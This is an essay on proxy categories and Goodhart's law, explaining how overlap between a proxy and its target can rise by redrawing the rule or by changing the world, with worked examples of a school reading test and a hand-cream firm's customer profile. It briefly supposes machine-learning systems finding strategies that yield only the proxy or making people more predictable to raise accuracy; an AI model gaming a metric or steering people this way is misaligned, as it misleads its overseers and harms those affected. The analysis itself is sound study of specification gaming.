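# Optimising a Proxy Category to Match Its Target: When Changing the World Closes the Gap

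## Proxy categories, target categories and Goodhart's law

A proxy category is a group that people pick out by a convenient rule because they cannot easily identify the group they want. A lender cannot observe who will repay a loan, so it lends to applicants above a certain credit score. A firm cannot know in advance who will buy, so it advertises to people who fit a profile of the likely customer. There is a large literature on how proxies go wrong once people rely on them. A proxy can also come to match its target because the people who use it change the world.

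A primary school wants to give extra help to children who struggle to read. Listening to every child at length would take weeks, so in September the teachers set a ten-minute test and put everyone below a cut-off into a reading group. The *target category*, T, is the set of things one cares about picking out or bringing about, which in this example is the children who struggle. The *proxy category*, P, is the set picked out by the rule that stands in for the target, which here is the children below the cut-off. The *true aim* is the purpose for which anyone wanted P to match T, which for the school is to have children who read well. The target and the true aim are easy to confuse, but a school could identify its struggling readers perfectly and then teach them nothing.

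### Measuring the match

Three ratios measure how well P matches T. Here |P ∩ T| is the number of things in both sets, and |P ∪ T| is the number in at least one.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|T|} \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|P \cap T|}{|P \cup T|}$$

Suppose a class has 30 children. Eight fall below the cut-off, ten actually struggle to read, and six do both. Precision is the share of children below the cut-off who struggle, 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of struggling readers who fall below the cut-off, 6 out of 10, or 60%. Overlap, which statisticians call the Jaccard index, is the number of children in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Twelve children are in at least one set (8 + 10 − 6), so the overlap is 6 out of 12, or 50%.

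Overlap is the stricter test because either of the other two ratios is easy to raise on its own. If the reading group includes all 30 children, recall rises to 100% but overlap drops to 33%. If it includes only the one child whose difficulty is obvious to everybody, precision is 100% but overlap is 10%. Overlap can never exceed the smaller of precision and recall, and it reaches 100% only when the two sets coincide. However, it treats missing a child who needs the group and including a child who doesn't as equally bad mistakes, and most teachers would disagree.

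### What Goodhart said, and what people remember

Most of the literature concerns measures, such as test scores or money totals, but a cut-off turns any measure into a category, so the lessons apply to categories too. The best-known lesson comes from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new way of managing money. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, calls the experience that followed troublesome and at times unhappy. Central banks in those years wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for something they could control more directly. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several measures of the money in an economy) that had so far moved most steadily with national income in cash terms.

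By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened them somewhat in any case, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) being struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed the law that any statistical regularity people have noticed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on some limited observation but no deeper analysis.

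McIntyre (2000) quotes a reference book's explanation of Goodhart's law, which is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset, so money can move out of whichever total the authorities are watching. Goodhart himself adds that an authority that has announced a target wants to show that it has met it, and may ignore any manipulation of the figures that it notices.

The wording most people now call Goodhart's law came later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’*, gave it the wording most people now use: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

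The two wordings make different claims. Goodhart's is about what happens to a regularity, a link between two quantities, when someone uses the first quantity to control the second. Strathern's is about any measure adopted as a target, and taken literally it is false. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* gives two counterexamples. A thermostat measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether a campaign against smallpox is working, however hard the campaigners try to reduce it. On this reading, the lesson is to aim at what one cares about, not at something believed to go along with it.

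That seems right, but the advice is harder to follow than the thermostat example suggests. Often people use a proxy because they cannot aim at the target directly. A health ministry, for example, sees reported infections, which can fall because clinics have stopped testing.

### Four ways for a proxy to break

Goodhart's sentence gives little explanation of why the link tends to collapse. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms, which he illustrated with basketball. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then described the four more formally. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and admits every state of the world in which M reaches some threshold. The admitted states are a proxy category in the sense used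 here.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant and the only unavoidable one. If the metric equals the goal plus some noise, selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise, so the winners tend to do worse on the goal than their scores suggest. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but the best player is 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties is probably worse. Selecting on the proxy is still better than choosing at random, and without better information, the highest score is the best bet.

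In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy to values so extreme that its usual relationship with the target no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, was that tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, but a line fitted to ordinary tall people would have predicted that he'd be a superb basketball player.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller might notice that tall people are good at basketball and start practising, but practice will not make them taller. Similarly, pupils do not learn more because their teachers write in higher marks. Garrabrant notes that this failure does not occur if one only selects cases where the proxy is already high, rather than intervening to raise it.

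Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Once scouts select on height, hopeful players have a reason to lie about theirs. Garrabrant thinks this is the main mechanism behind the original law, which fits the story of the banks and their new assets.

The variants often occur together. In 1902 the French administration in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid residents one cent for every rat's tail. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells what followed. Tailless rats ran about the city, perhaps because people had left them alive to breed, and some residents set up rat farms. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

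### Proxy failure, and when it does not happen

John and colleagues propose the name *proxy failure* for all such cases, meaning a divergence, possibly partial, between proxy and goal. In their account, pressure towards proxy failure arises when somebody rewards or selects on the basis of the proxy and the system is complex enough to contain ways of producing the proxy without the goal, such as a rat farm. No one has to intend this, because a machine-learning system that tries many strategies will eventually find ones that produce only the proxy.

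Divergence alone does not make anybody worse off, and the philosopher Sven Neth uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which maximising the proxy eventually lowers what one really values. A toy case from Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, brings out the difference. Suppose the value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources impose the constraint

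$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best feasible world has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. But only happiness is easy to measure, so the planners maximise it alone and end with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This total of 4.25 is a loss if they began with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a gain if they began with 2 of each, for a total of 4. The policy and the final state are the same in both cases, and in both a better world was feasible.

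Neth's general result is that maximising such a partial proxy will eventually leave things worse than they were if some feature the proxy omits is now above its lowest level and every feasible world with that feature at its lowest is worse than the present one. This is plausible for a department that counts publications and ignores whether the papers matter. However, the result concerns the long run and gives no timescale for the decline.

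Goodhart's law describes a tendency that has limits. John and colleagues say that pressure towards failure does not guarantee failure. School grades can inflate for years and still rank pupils usefully. Divergence may be impossible where the proxy is causally tied to the goal, as biologists suppose for certain signals that a weak animal cannot fake. For some pairs of proxy and goal, optimising the proxy harder even raises the goal faster, which is known as the reverse Goodhart problem.

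### The puzzle

In all these cases someone optimises the proxy, and whether it still matches the goal is a side effect. Now suppose that someone is rewarded for the match itself. The head of the primary school has bought the reading test and wants it to look accurate, so she cares about overlap, which was 50% in September. She does not change the questions or the cut-off, and the eight children in the reading group stay there all year.

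Overlap can rise because the class teacher notices the four struggling readers whom the test missed, and by June they read well. Now only six children struggle, all of them in the group of eight, so overlap is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Overlap can also rise because the reading group is slow and dull, and the two children who never belonged in it fall behind. Now twelve children struggle, including all eight in the group, so overlap is 8 out of 12, or 67%. The test looks better than it did in September in both cases, although four more children can read in the first and two fewer in the second. If the head had watched precision instead, the harmful year would have looked better, because precision would have risen to 100% that year but stayed at 75% in the other case.

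This is consistent with Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish selecting among existing states of the world from intervening to change them. They treat intervention as a further source of error because it can break the relationship the regulator relied on. But intervention can also create a relationship that did not exist before. An optimiser rewarded for overlap between the proxy and target categories has an incentive to do this, and there is more than one way to increase the overlap by changing the world.

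Goodhart's law still applies, but to the overlap between P and T. Overlap is only a stand-in for the true aim, and pressure to increase it can weaken its link to that aim even as P and T become more closely matched. Whether the better figure in June is good news depends on how it came about, and the head would have to listen to the children read to find out.

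## Two ways to make a category match: redraw it or change the world

The head of the primary school kept her test and let the children change, but she could have changed the test instead. Suppose she had switched to a longer test in September, and the new reading group contained the six struggling readers the old test had caught, three of the four it had missed, and one child who reads well. The group would have ten children, including nine of the ten struggling readers, so overlap would be 9 out of 11, or 82%, before anyone had taught a lesson.

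This is *redrawing*, or raising overlap by changing the rule that defines the proxy category and leaving the world as it is. What happened in her school was *steering*, or raising overlap by changing the things classified to fit the proxy. A firm whose buyers do not fit its customer profile can likewise rewrite the profile or go after buyers who fit it. A machine-learning system can become more accurate by learning more about people or by making them more predictable. You can't tell from the overlap figure alone which of the two has happened.

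### A correlation has no direction

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad asks how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning of their own, rather than meaning borrowed from the people who read them. He compares the difficulty to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, thinks much of the work on this problem has focused on how symbols could get meaning in theory, when it should have focused on whether a particular symbol tracks a particular thing. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, he proposes a test. A variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable Y in the world, within a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X lets one predict Y well in those environments.

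An agent here can be as simple as a thermostat. Membership of a category is also a variable, with the values "in" and "out", so the same test applies to categories. P stands for T wherever knowing who is in P lets one predict well who is in T.

The set E matters because almost any symbol works in some environment. Armstrong's best illustration, in *Syntax vs semantics alarm better example than thermostat*, is a greenhouse that ought to be empty. An alarm that goes off when the opening door breaks a circuit will catch a passer-by or a naive burglar. But a burglar can climb through a window, and the wind can blow the door open, so the alarm is a much better guide to the state of the circuit than to whether anyone is inside. A heat-detecting camera works in more environments, though a bear might set it off, and a human guard is harder to fool than either. Even so, a burglar who spray-paints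 the camera and walks in through the door will escape the camera but trip the alarm. No detector works in every environment, so Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, asks what an agent's symbols stand for and in which contexts, not just whether they stand for anything.

One measure of how well X predicts Y is their mutual information, which is the amount of uncertainty about Y that disappears when one learns X. If H stands for uncertainty (entropy, in bits), then

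$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

The two expressions on the right are always equal, so knowing X gives as much information about Y as knowing Y gives about X. Overlap is also symmetric, because swapping P and T in the formula doesn't change the result.

Suppose a kitchen has a thermometer, and a study has a thermostat that controls the heating and that the owner sets to a different temperature each day. After a hundred days, the thermometer's readings predict the kitchen's temperature very well, and the thermostat's settings predict the study's equally well. Someone given only the two columns of numbers could not tell which came from which room. They could find out by opening the windows, because the thermometer's reading would fall along with the kitchen's temperature, while the heating would bring the study back to its setting.

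Armstrong also accepts a low value of H(Y | X) as a sign that X stands for Y, but under steering this test can give a different result from mutual information. If the owner leaves the dial at 20°C all winter and the study stays at 20°C, the setting leaves no uncertainty about the temperature, so H(Y | X) is zero. But mutual information is also zero, because there was no uncertainty for the setting to remove. Steering can make a feature easy to predict by making it the same everywhere. In the school, if the teachers had taught all ten struggling readers to read well, T would have been empty by June and overlap would have dropped to zero, even though this was the best possible outcome.

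### Which side is about the other

A map and its territory carry the same information about each other, but only the map is about anything. In *Teleosemantics!*, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, explains this with the theory of that name, which holds that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. Map-makers, for example, adjust the map until it fits the coast. Demski acknowledges that changing the coast could also improve the fit, but answers that the process mainly selects the map. Similarly, someone who reports that it is snowing picks a report that is already true rather than using all their powers to make it true.

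The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that philosophers arrived at similar theories partly through the problem of error. Suppose a belief is about whatever causes it, and Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On this theory she has made no mistake, because foxes are among the causes of her belief, so the belief means "a cat or a small fox". Teleological theories allow for error by tying a mental state's meaning to its function, usually what evolution or learning selected it for, because a state whose function is to indicate cats can fail to do so.

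However, functions can be hard to pin down. Certain ocean bacteria need to avoid oxygen, and they carry tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment that has little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The philosopher Fred Dretske noticed that it is unclear whether this counts as an error. It does if the magnets' function is to indicate sediment without oxygen, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. A school may have the same trouble with its test. If the children who struggle to read have always been the ones who do badly in tests, the teachers' reasons for keeping the test may not settle whether its function is to identify children who struggle to read or children who do badly in tests.

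Anyone who redraws a category at least chooses the rule for how well it fits the world. When the head keeps her old test and the children change, the match is just as real, but she has no new reason to think the test describes children well.

Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*, and usually illustrate it with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* retells it, a woman sends her husband to the grocery store with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists are identical at the checkout, but the husband's has a world-to-word direction of fit, because the cart should match the list, while the detective's is word-to-world, because the list should match the cart. If "bananas" is on the list and there are none in the cart, the husband should fetch some and the detective should cross the word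 out.

Redrawing treats the proxy as a detective's list, which is corrected to fit the world, while steering treats it as a shopping list, which the world is changed to fit. A category can shift from one role to the other without anyone deciding that it should. The teachers introduced the reading test to record who struggled, but if the reading group is dull enough to make good readers fall behind, being one of the eight names on the list starts to cause the struggling it was meant to record.

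Some philosophers, including John Searle, think that certain statements have both directions of fit at once, as when a group makes squirrel pelts money by declaring them to be money. Arto Laitinen argues in *Against representations with two directions of fit* that this cannot be right. If a statement and the world both ought to change whenever they don't match, a husband with "bananas" on his shopping list but none in his cart should cross out the word and also fetch some bananas, and the list would be wrong again.

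Redrawing a category while also changing the world can produce a worse match than doing either alone. Suppose the head brings in the longer test, and in the same year the class teacher teaches the four children whom the old test missed. The longer test alone would give an overlap of 82%, and the teaching alone would give 75%. Together they leave ten children in the reading group, of whom only six still struggle, so the overlap is 60%.

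Demski does not claim to have a complete theory, and grants that one would have to cover both directions of fit. Lying is a further problem, because a liar chooses words for their effect on the listener rather than for their accuracy. Demski had criticised a rival theory for failing to define lying properly, and admits that teleosemantics appears to have the same problem. The suggested solution is to replace the single notion of meaning with several, such as what a speaker is trying to describe and what the speaker wants others to believe. This seems sensible for categories too. A head who picks a test to impress the governors is optimising for their approval, not for the test's fit to the children or the children's fit to the test.

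A steerer may keep P and T closely matched while knowing very little about either. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that a device can regulate a system well only if the device is itself a model of what it regulates, which became known as the good regulator theorem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original proof covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They prove that if a device can keep itself and its surroundings within some set of good states, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about those surroundings and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop is a good regulator by this definition, and an observer can attribute only one belief to it, which never changes.

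### Distinctions and definitions

Armstrong's test for symbols depends on a set of environments, and steering can control which environments occur. In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* he calls a rule a *distinction* if it separates the members of a category from everything else in the environments one expects to meet, and a *definition* if it also extends correctly to new ones. Most people learned what a dog is from examples, and they easily recognise breeds they have never seen.

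Someone who grew up seeing only small black dogs, and no other small black things, could identify dogs perfectly by the distinction "small and black". Suppose they later come across white poodles and many black rocks. If they extend their examples in the natural way, they get the usual idea of a dog, but if they extend the distinction, they count the rocks as dogs and exclude the poodles. Armstrong assumes here that there is one natural way to extend the examples, though he notes that there could be many.

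He applies the same idea to a nail factory. The weight of a factory's output is a good way to tell productive nail factories from unproductive ones. But once weight becomes the objective, managers can make each nail much heavier, which does nothing for the people who buy nails. This creates a new environment in which weight no longer separates productive factories from unproductive ones.

Steering can also do the opposite and keep the world in the environment where the distinction works. Suppose the ministry that set the target also fixes the size and quality of every nail and sends inspectors to check. Now twice the weight means twice as many usable nails, so weight looks like a definition of output and would pass any test people ran in the inspected factories. But if the inspectors stopped coming, the managers could go back to making heavy nails.

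Some steering has effects that last without inspectors. Children who learn to read in October can still read in June. But the test is no better than before, so if the next September's class resembles the old one, overlap will be back at 50%. With the longer test, overlap would start that year at 82%.

### The limits of redrawing

Redrawing a category can also take it far from its target if one keeps adjusting it to fit the latest cases. Armstrong imagines that the person who knew only small black dogs next meets wolves and Saint Bernards, and widens the category to include both. If they accept this as the meaning of "dog" before they meet all the other animals, they may end up with a category of dogs and wolves, which they would not have reached if they had met all the animals at once.

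An easier trick is to redefine the target. If the school defines a struggling reader as any child below the cut-off, the overlap will always be 100%. In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, Zack Davis considers a person who is sad about not being funny and changes the definition of "funny" to include their own jokes. This may cheer them up, but it also makes them less likely to notice that they could get funnier by practising.

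Davis argues mainly against a more respectable idea, that category boundaries are like national borders. On this view, no boundary is true or false, so people may as well draw it wherever the consequences are best. Davis replies that a category is a compressed message about the world, and that some messages inform the listener better than others. Suppose someone has picked a whole number from 1 to 8 at random. The best guess is 4.5, and the expected squared error (the average squared distance between the guess and the number) is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 5, while learning whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8 reduces it to 1.25, even though both rule out half the possibilities.

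The longer example is a factory that sorts objects from a conveyor belt. About 48% of them are *bleggs*, which are blue and egg-shaped and contain the metal vanadium. Another 48% are *rubes*, which score low for blueness and egg shape and contain no vanadium, and the remaining 4% are something else. Blueness and egg shape are each scored from 0 to 7, and vanadium is scored 1 or 0. Davis calculates how wrong the best guess about an object will be using these natural categories, and then using gerrymandered ones with squiggly boundaries.

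| What one knows about the object | Expected squared error, all three features | Expected squared error, shape and vanadium only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.63 | 6.94 |
| Its natural category | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| Its gerrymandered category | 4.12 | 1.81 |

The gerrymandered categories are still quite useful, but they leave about three times as much error as the natural ones. The last column is for someone who does not care about colour. People's values can determine which features are worth predicting and how much each one matters, but once those are set, which categories predict the features best is a fact about the objects.

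Davis presents an objector who argues that how we draw a category affects more than prediction, and that some of the other effects may matter morally. On this view, we could reasonably give up a little accuracy for a larger moral gain, and anyone may define a word as they like if they accept the drawbacks.

In reply, Davis asks where a preference for a squiggly boundary would come from in practice. Suppose the engineer who programs the sorting machine secretly owns a share of the supplier, and the factory pays $2 for each object the machine labels a blegg and $1 for each one it labels a rube. The supplier earns an average of 144 cents per object with the natural categories and about 156 with the gerrymandered ones. The engineer has a good reason to prefer the gerrymandered categories because they overcharge the factory. Davis calls this partial deception, and argues that announcing the new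 definition does not change much. A dealer who delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver ones can write "60 gold, 20 silver" on the receipt, either by lying or by using "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers. If the buyer already expects a third of the "gold" to be silver, they learn the same thing from the receipt in both cases.

This is a good argument against the engineer, but it does not fully answer the objector. A school that sets a generous cut-off because missing a child is worse than including one too many is not deceiving anybody. Davis could say that the school cares more about one kind of error, which the theory allows. In a harder case, Davis concedes that perhaps people should call meat substitutes "meat", even poor ones, if doing so would prevent a great deal of animal suffering. Davis insists only that the loss of accuracy is real and that nobody can define it away.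 The objector had already offered to accept that loss, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether it is worth accepting and whether the people who rely on the word know about it.

Neither side of this dispute considers changing the objects. The figure of 4.12 depends on which objects come down the conveyor belt. If the supplier stopped sending the ones that the natural and gerrymandered boundaries classify differently, the two sets of categories would predict equally well.

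Dairy farmers in the late nineteenth century wanted something similar. Margarine looked enough like butter for shoppers to confuse the two, so the farmers pushed for laws that would require manufacturers to dye it pink. Under such a law, shoppers could rely on colour to tell them apart because the margarine had changed, and they did not need a new definition of butter or a better way to recognise it. The burden fell on margarine manufacturers and on people who preferred margarine, who now had to eat it dyed pink.

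## A worked example: a firm's customer profile and its actual customers

In this imaginary example, a firm sells hand cream in a town of 1,000 people. It believes that its typical customer is between 18 and 35, so its customer profile covers the 200 people in the town who are that age. They are the proxy category, P. The target category, T, is the 150 people who actually buy the cream, of whom 90 are in that age range and 60 are older.

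There are 260 people in at least one category (200 + 150 − 90), so overlap is 90/260, or 35%. The owner really wants customers to be well served, meaning that the cream does them good and is worth its price. However, the owner pays the marketing manager a bonus for raising overlap.

### Five ways to earn the bonus

The manager could refit the profile. The sales records show that swimmers buy a lot of hand cream, because chlorine dries the skin, so the new profile is the 160 members of the town's swimming pool, of whom 110 are buyers. Now 200 people are in at least one category, and overlap is 110/200, or 55%. This is redrawing, since nobody in the town does anything differently. The firm has the same number of customers but a more accurate profile of them. If a batch of cream goes bad and the firm writes to everyone in its profile, it will reach 110 buyers instead of 90 and send 40 fewer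 letters.

The manager could also keep the old profile and advertise to it. Suppose 60 young people who had never bought the cream start buying it. The firm now has 210 customers, of whom 150 are in the profile. The new buyers were already in the profile, so the number of people in at least one category is still 260, and overlap is 150/260, or 58%. This is steering if the adverts caused the 60 to buy the cream, which a real firm would need an experiment to establish.

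A cheaper way to steer is to stop serving the 60 older buyers, perhaps by closing the shop next to the retirement flats. The 90 remaining customers all fit the profile, so overlap rises to 90/200, or 45%. But the profile is no better for predicting which young people buy hand cream, and the firm has lost two-fifths of its customers.

Or the manager could give a free sample to everyone in the profile and record each one as a purchase. The firm's records would then show 260 buyers, including all 200 people in the profile, for an overlap of 200/260, or 77%. Real buying has not changed, so the real overlap is still 35%. This is *gaming*, which means changing the signs used in a measurement without changing what they were meant to show. Armstrong retells an old story of the same trick in *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* Plato is supposed to have defined humans as featherless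 bipeds, so Diogenes plucked a chicken and presented it as Plato's man. Plato then added "with broad flat nails" to the definition. The owner could likewise count only the cream that people pay for, but the manager could get around that by selling the samples for a penny.

Finally, the manager could run the same advertising campaign with the slogan "Not your mother's hand cream". It wins the same 60 young buyers, but 40 of the 60 older customers take offence and stop buying. The firm then has 170 customers, 150 of them in the profile, so the overlap is 150/220, or 68%.

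| Move | People in profile | Buyers | In both | In at least one | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 150 | 90 | 260 | 35% |
| (a) Refit the profile | 160 | 150 | 110 | 200 | 55% |
| (b) Advertise to the profile | 200 | 210 | 150 | 260 | 58% |
| (c) Stop serving the older buyers | 200 | 90 | 90 | 200 | 45% |
| (d) Record free samples as purchases | 200 | 260 on paper, 150 in fact | 200 on paper | 260 | 77% on paper |
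| (e) Advertise with the insulting slogan | 200 | 170 | 150 | 220 | 68% |

If the owner catches the trick with the free samples, the manager earns the largest bonus with the insulting slogan. It leaves overlap ten points higher than the plain campaign does, although the firm ends up with 170 customers instead of 210. Both campaigns won the same young buyers, so the extra ten points come entirely from losing 40 older customers.

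### Why losing customers raises overlap

Let p be the number of people in the profile, i the number of buyers inside it and o the number of buyers outside it. Then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{i}{p + o}.$$

Buyers outside the profile appear only in the denominator. Each one is a mistake in the profile, and the firm can remove that mistake by dropping the customer.

The formula also lets us compare the effects of winning and losing customers. Winning a buyer inside the profile raises overlap by 1/(p + o), while losing one outside it raises overlap by about i/(p + o)², which is the first amount multiplied by the current overlap. At the starting overlap of 35%, losing an older customer therefore does about a third as much for the manager's bonus as winning a young one. The manager can get from 35% to 45% either by winning 27 young customers or by losing all 60 older ones, and losing customers is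 usually easier. The incentive to lose customers also gets stronger as the match improves. At 77% overlap, losing an older customer does about three-quarters as much for the bonus as winning a young one.

By then, however, there may be no young customers left to win. If all 200 people in the profile buy the cream and no older customer leaves, the firm has 260 customers and an overlap of 77%. The records look exactly the same after the manager has given out the free samples. With this profile, overlap can go above 77% only if the firm loses older customers. At 100% overlap, it has 200 customers, all young. That is ten fewer than it had after the plain campaign, when overlap was 58%.

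A reader's comment on Armstrong's post *All I know is Goodhart* works through a case with the same shape. Suppose that what someone really wants is

$$U = x + 2y,$$

but y has been 10 for as long as they can remember, so they have never noticed that it matters, and they try to increase only x. Both draw on one pool of resources, so x + y cannot exceed 20. At first x is 2 and U is 22. Increasing x to 10 uses up the spare resources and raises U to 30. After that every increase in x comes at the expense of y, and when x reaches 20 there is no y left and U is 20, which is lower than at the start. The proxy, x, rises the whole time.

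In the town, the number of customers can rise from 150 to 260 and then fall to 200, while overlap keeps rising from 35% to 100%. One difference is that the firm still ends with more customers than it started with. An owner who compared only the first and last years would see a perfect match and 50 more customers, and would have no reason to suspect that the firm once had 260.

Overlap can also fall when the firm gains customers. Suppose a magazine article about the cream brings in 60 new customers, all over 35. The firm now has 210 customers, as many as after the plain campaign, but 320 people are in at least one category and overlap has dropped to 90/320, or 28%. A manager who knew about the article in advance would have a financial reason to stop it.

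*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes a related conflict in machine learning. People may change their features in response to a classifier, as when loan applicants pay off a credit card, and these changes can also affect the outcome it predicts. In one example there are two clusters of people, one with a good true outcome and one with a bad one. Some of the people in the bad cluster can't reach the good outcome by any change to their features. One classifier gives only the people in the good cluster a reason to move. It classifies everyone correctly, because the good cluster is still good after moving and the bad cluster stays where it was. The classifier that most improves people's outcomes is less accurate. So even a classifier with 100% accuracy may not have the best effect on the people it classifies, and a designer who cares about both accuracy and outcomes may have to give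 up some of one for the other.

The owner might try to avoid the problem by paying the manager for precision, which is the share of people in the profile who buy. Precision is 45% both at the start and after the firm drops its older customers, and 75% after either advertising campaign. A manager paid for precision would neither gain nor lose by insulting older customers, and might still choose the slogan for some other reason. Recall, the share of buyers who are in the profile, would be a worse choice than overlap, because it reaches 100% as soon as the firm has driven away everyone outside the profile.

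### A correlation that misleads

If we leave out the free samples, overlap and the number of buyers tend to be high together, with a correlation of about 0.49 across the starting point and the other four moves in the table. An analyst with these five pairs of figures might reasonably report that overlap is a fair guide to how many customers the firm has.

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* argues that this kind of correlation is the wrong thing to look at when optimising a proxy, or surrogate. Its example is the Watt governor, a feedback device that adjusts a steam engine's supply of steam to match demand. Optimising a surrogate also relies on feedback, which is meant to ensure that the target improves whenever the surrogate does. The optimising stops being useful once a proposed improvement in the surrogate no longer comes with one in the target. This can happen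 whether the correlation is high or low.

The owner wants to increase the number of well-served customers. If everyone who buys the cream is happy with it, the plain campaign passes this test, because it raises overlap by 23 points and gains the firm 60 customers. Adding the slogan fails the test, because it raises overlap by another ten points but loses the firm 40 customers. The owner can see this only by comparing the two campaigns directly. Compared with doing nothing, the campaign with the slogan looks good, because it raises overlap by 34 points and brings in 20 more customers than it drives away.

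### What happens when customers return the cream

The firm promises a full refund to anyone who is unhappy. Suppose that within a month of the plain campaign, 50 of the 60 new buyers return the cream. The firm now has 160 customers, 100 of them in the profile, and overlap falls to 100/260, or 38%. Only four of the 23 points the campaign added remain. If the owner calculated the manager's bonus on the last day of the campaign, it may still reflect all 23.

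If the buyers won by the slogan return the cream at the same rate, the result is worse. The firm has 120 customers, 30 fewer than before it did any advertising. But overlap is 100/220, or 45%, so on this measure the slogan still looks better than both the plain campaign and doing nothing.

An obvious remedy is to include the number of buyers in the score, for example by multiplying overlap by that number. The table below shows this score on the last day of the campaign and after the refunds. The score counts only real purchases, so the free samples would leave it at its starting value.

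| Move | Overlap × buyers, last day | Buyers after refunds | Overlap × buyers, after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 51.9 | 150 | 51.9 |
| (a) Refit the profile | 82.5 | 150 | 82.5 |
| (b) Advertise to the profile | 121.2 | 160 | 61.5 |
| (c) Stop serving the older buyers | 40.5 | 90 | 40.5 |
| (e) Advertise with the insulting slogan | 115.9 | 120 | 54.5 |

On the last day of the campaign, the new score ranks the plain campaign first, the slogan second, and dropping the older customers below doing nothing. After the refunds, refitting the profile ranks clearly first, because most of the campaigns' gains have disappeared and the refit did not depend on anybody liking the cream.

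This is better than overlap alone, but it can still reward a change that loses customers. After the refunds, the slogan scores slightly higher than the starting point, 54.5 against 51.9, although the firm has lost 30 customers because of it. A multiplied score lets a close enough match make up for lost customers, and nothing in the owner's aim justifies that.

Adding overlap and customer numbers instead of multiplying them means choosing how many points each customer is worth. On the last day of the campaign, the slogan is ahead of the plain campaign by 10.5 points of overlap and behind by 40 customers, so the plain campaign wins only if a customer is worth more than about 0.26 points. A value of 0.18 is enough to make dropping the older customers score worse than doing nothing. If the owner chose 0.2, closing the shop next to the retirement flats would lower the score, but the slogan that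 insults the people who live there would still score higher than the plain campaign.

A fixed rule has the same weakness. Suppose the owner notices what closing the shop would do and announces that the manager will get no bonus if the firm ends the campaign with fewer than 150 customers. This rules out closing the shop but not using the slogan, which leaves the firm with 170 customers on the last day.

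Armstrong is fairly hopeful about what such partial knowledge can do. *All I know is Goodhart* considers an agent that knows only its proxy and the fact that maximising it would leave the true objective worse off than some default policy would. Armstrong shows that this is enough to stop the agent from simply maximising the proxy, because it now has reason to expect that whatever the proxy leaves out will suffer. One commenter replies that the agent will just find a very different policy that also scores high on the proxy and that the new information does not count against, since "You can't get too much work from a single bit of information." The commenter seems to be right in this example, because the manager who gives up closing the shop and writes a rude slogan is doing much the same thing. A rule against driving away existing customers would work better, but the owner would have had to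 think of the slogan, or something like it, beforehand.

The score may also not need to include overlap at all. An owner who wants satisfied customers can simply count them after the refunds and ignore the profile. The plain campaign then comes first with 160, as long as the ten extra customers are worth what the adverts cost. Overlap helps a firm decide where to send its letters, and the refit improves that decision. But it gives the firm no reason to advertise, or to stop serving someone, beyond what the count of satisfied customers already covers.

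### Customers who come back

Even the number of lasting customers is a stand-in for what the owner wants. Suppose the cream gives older people a rash that appears only after years of use. Closing the shop next to the retirement flats would then benefit the people who live there, though it would lower every score that counts buyers. Whether a firm should lose a group of customers depends on how the product affects them, which neither the profile nor the sales records show.

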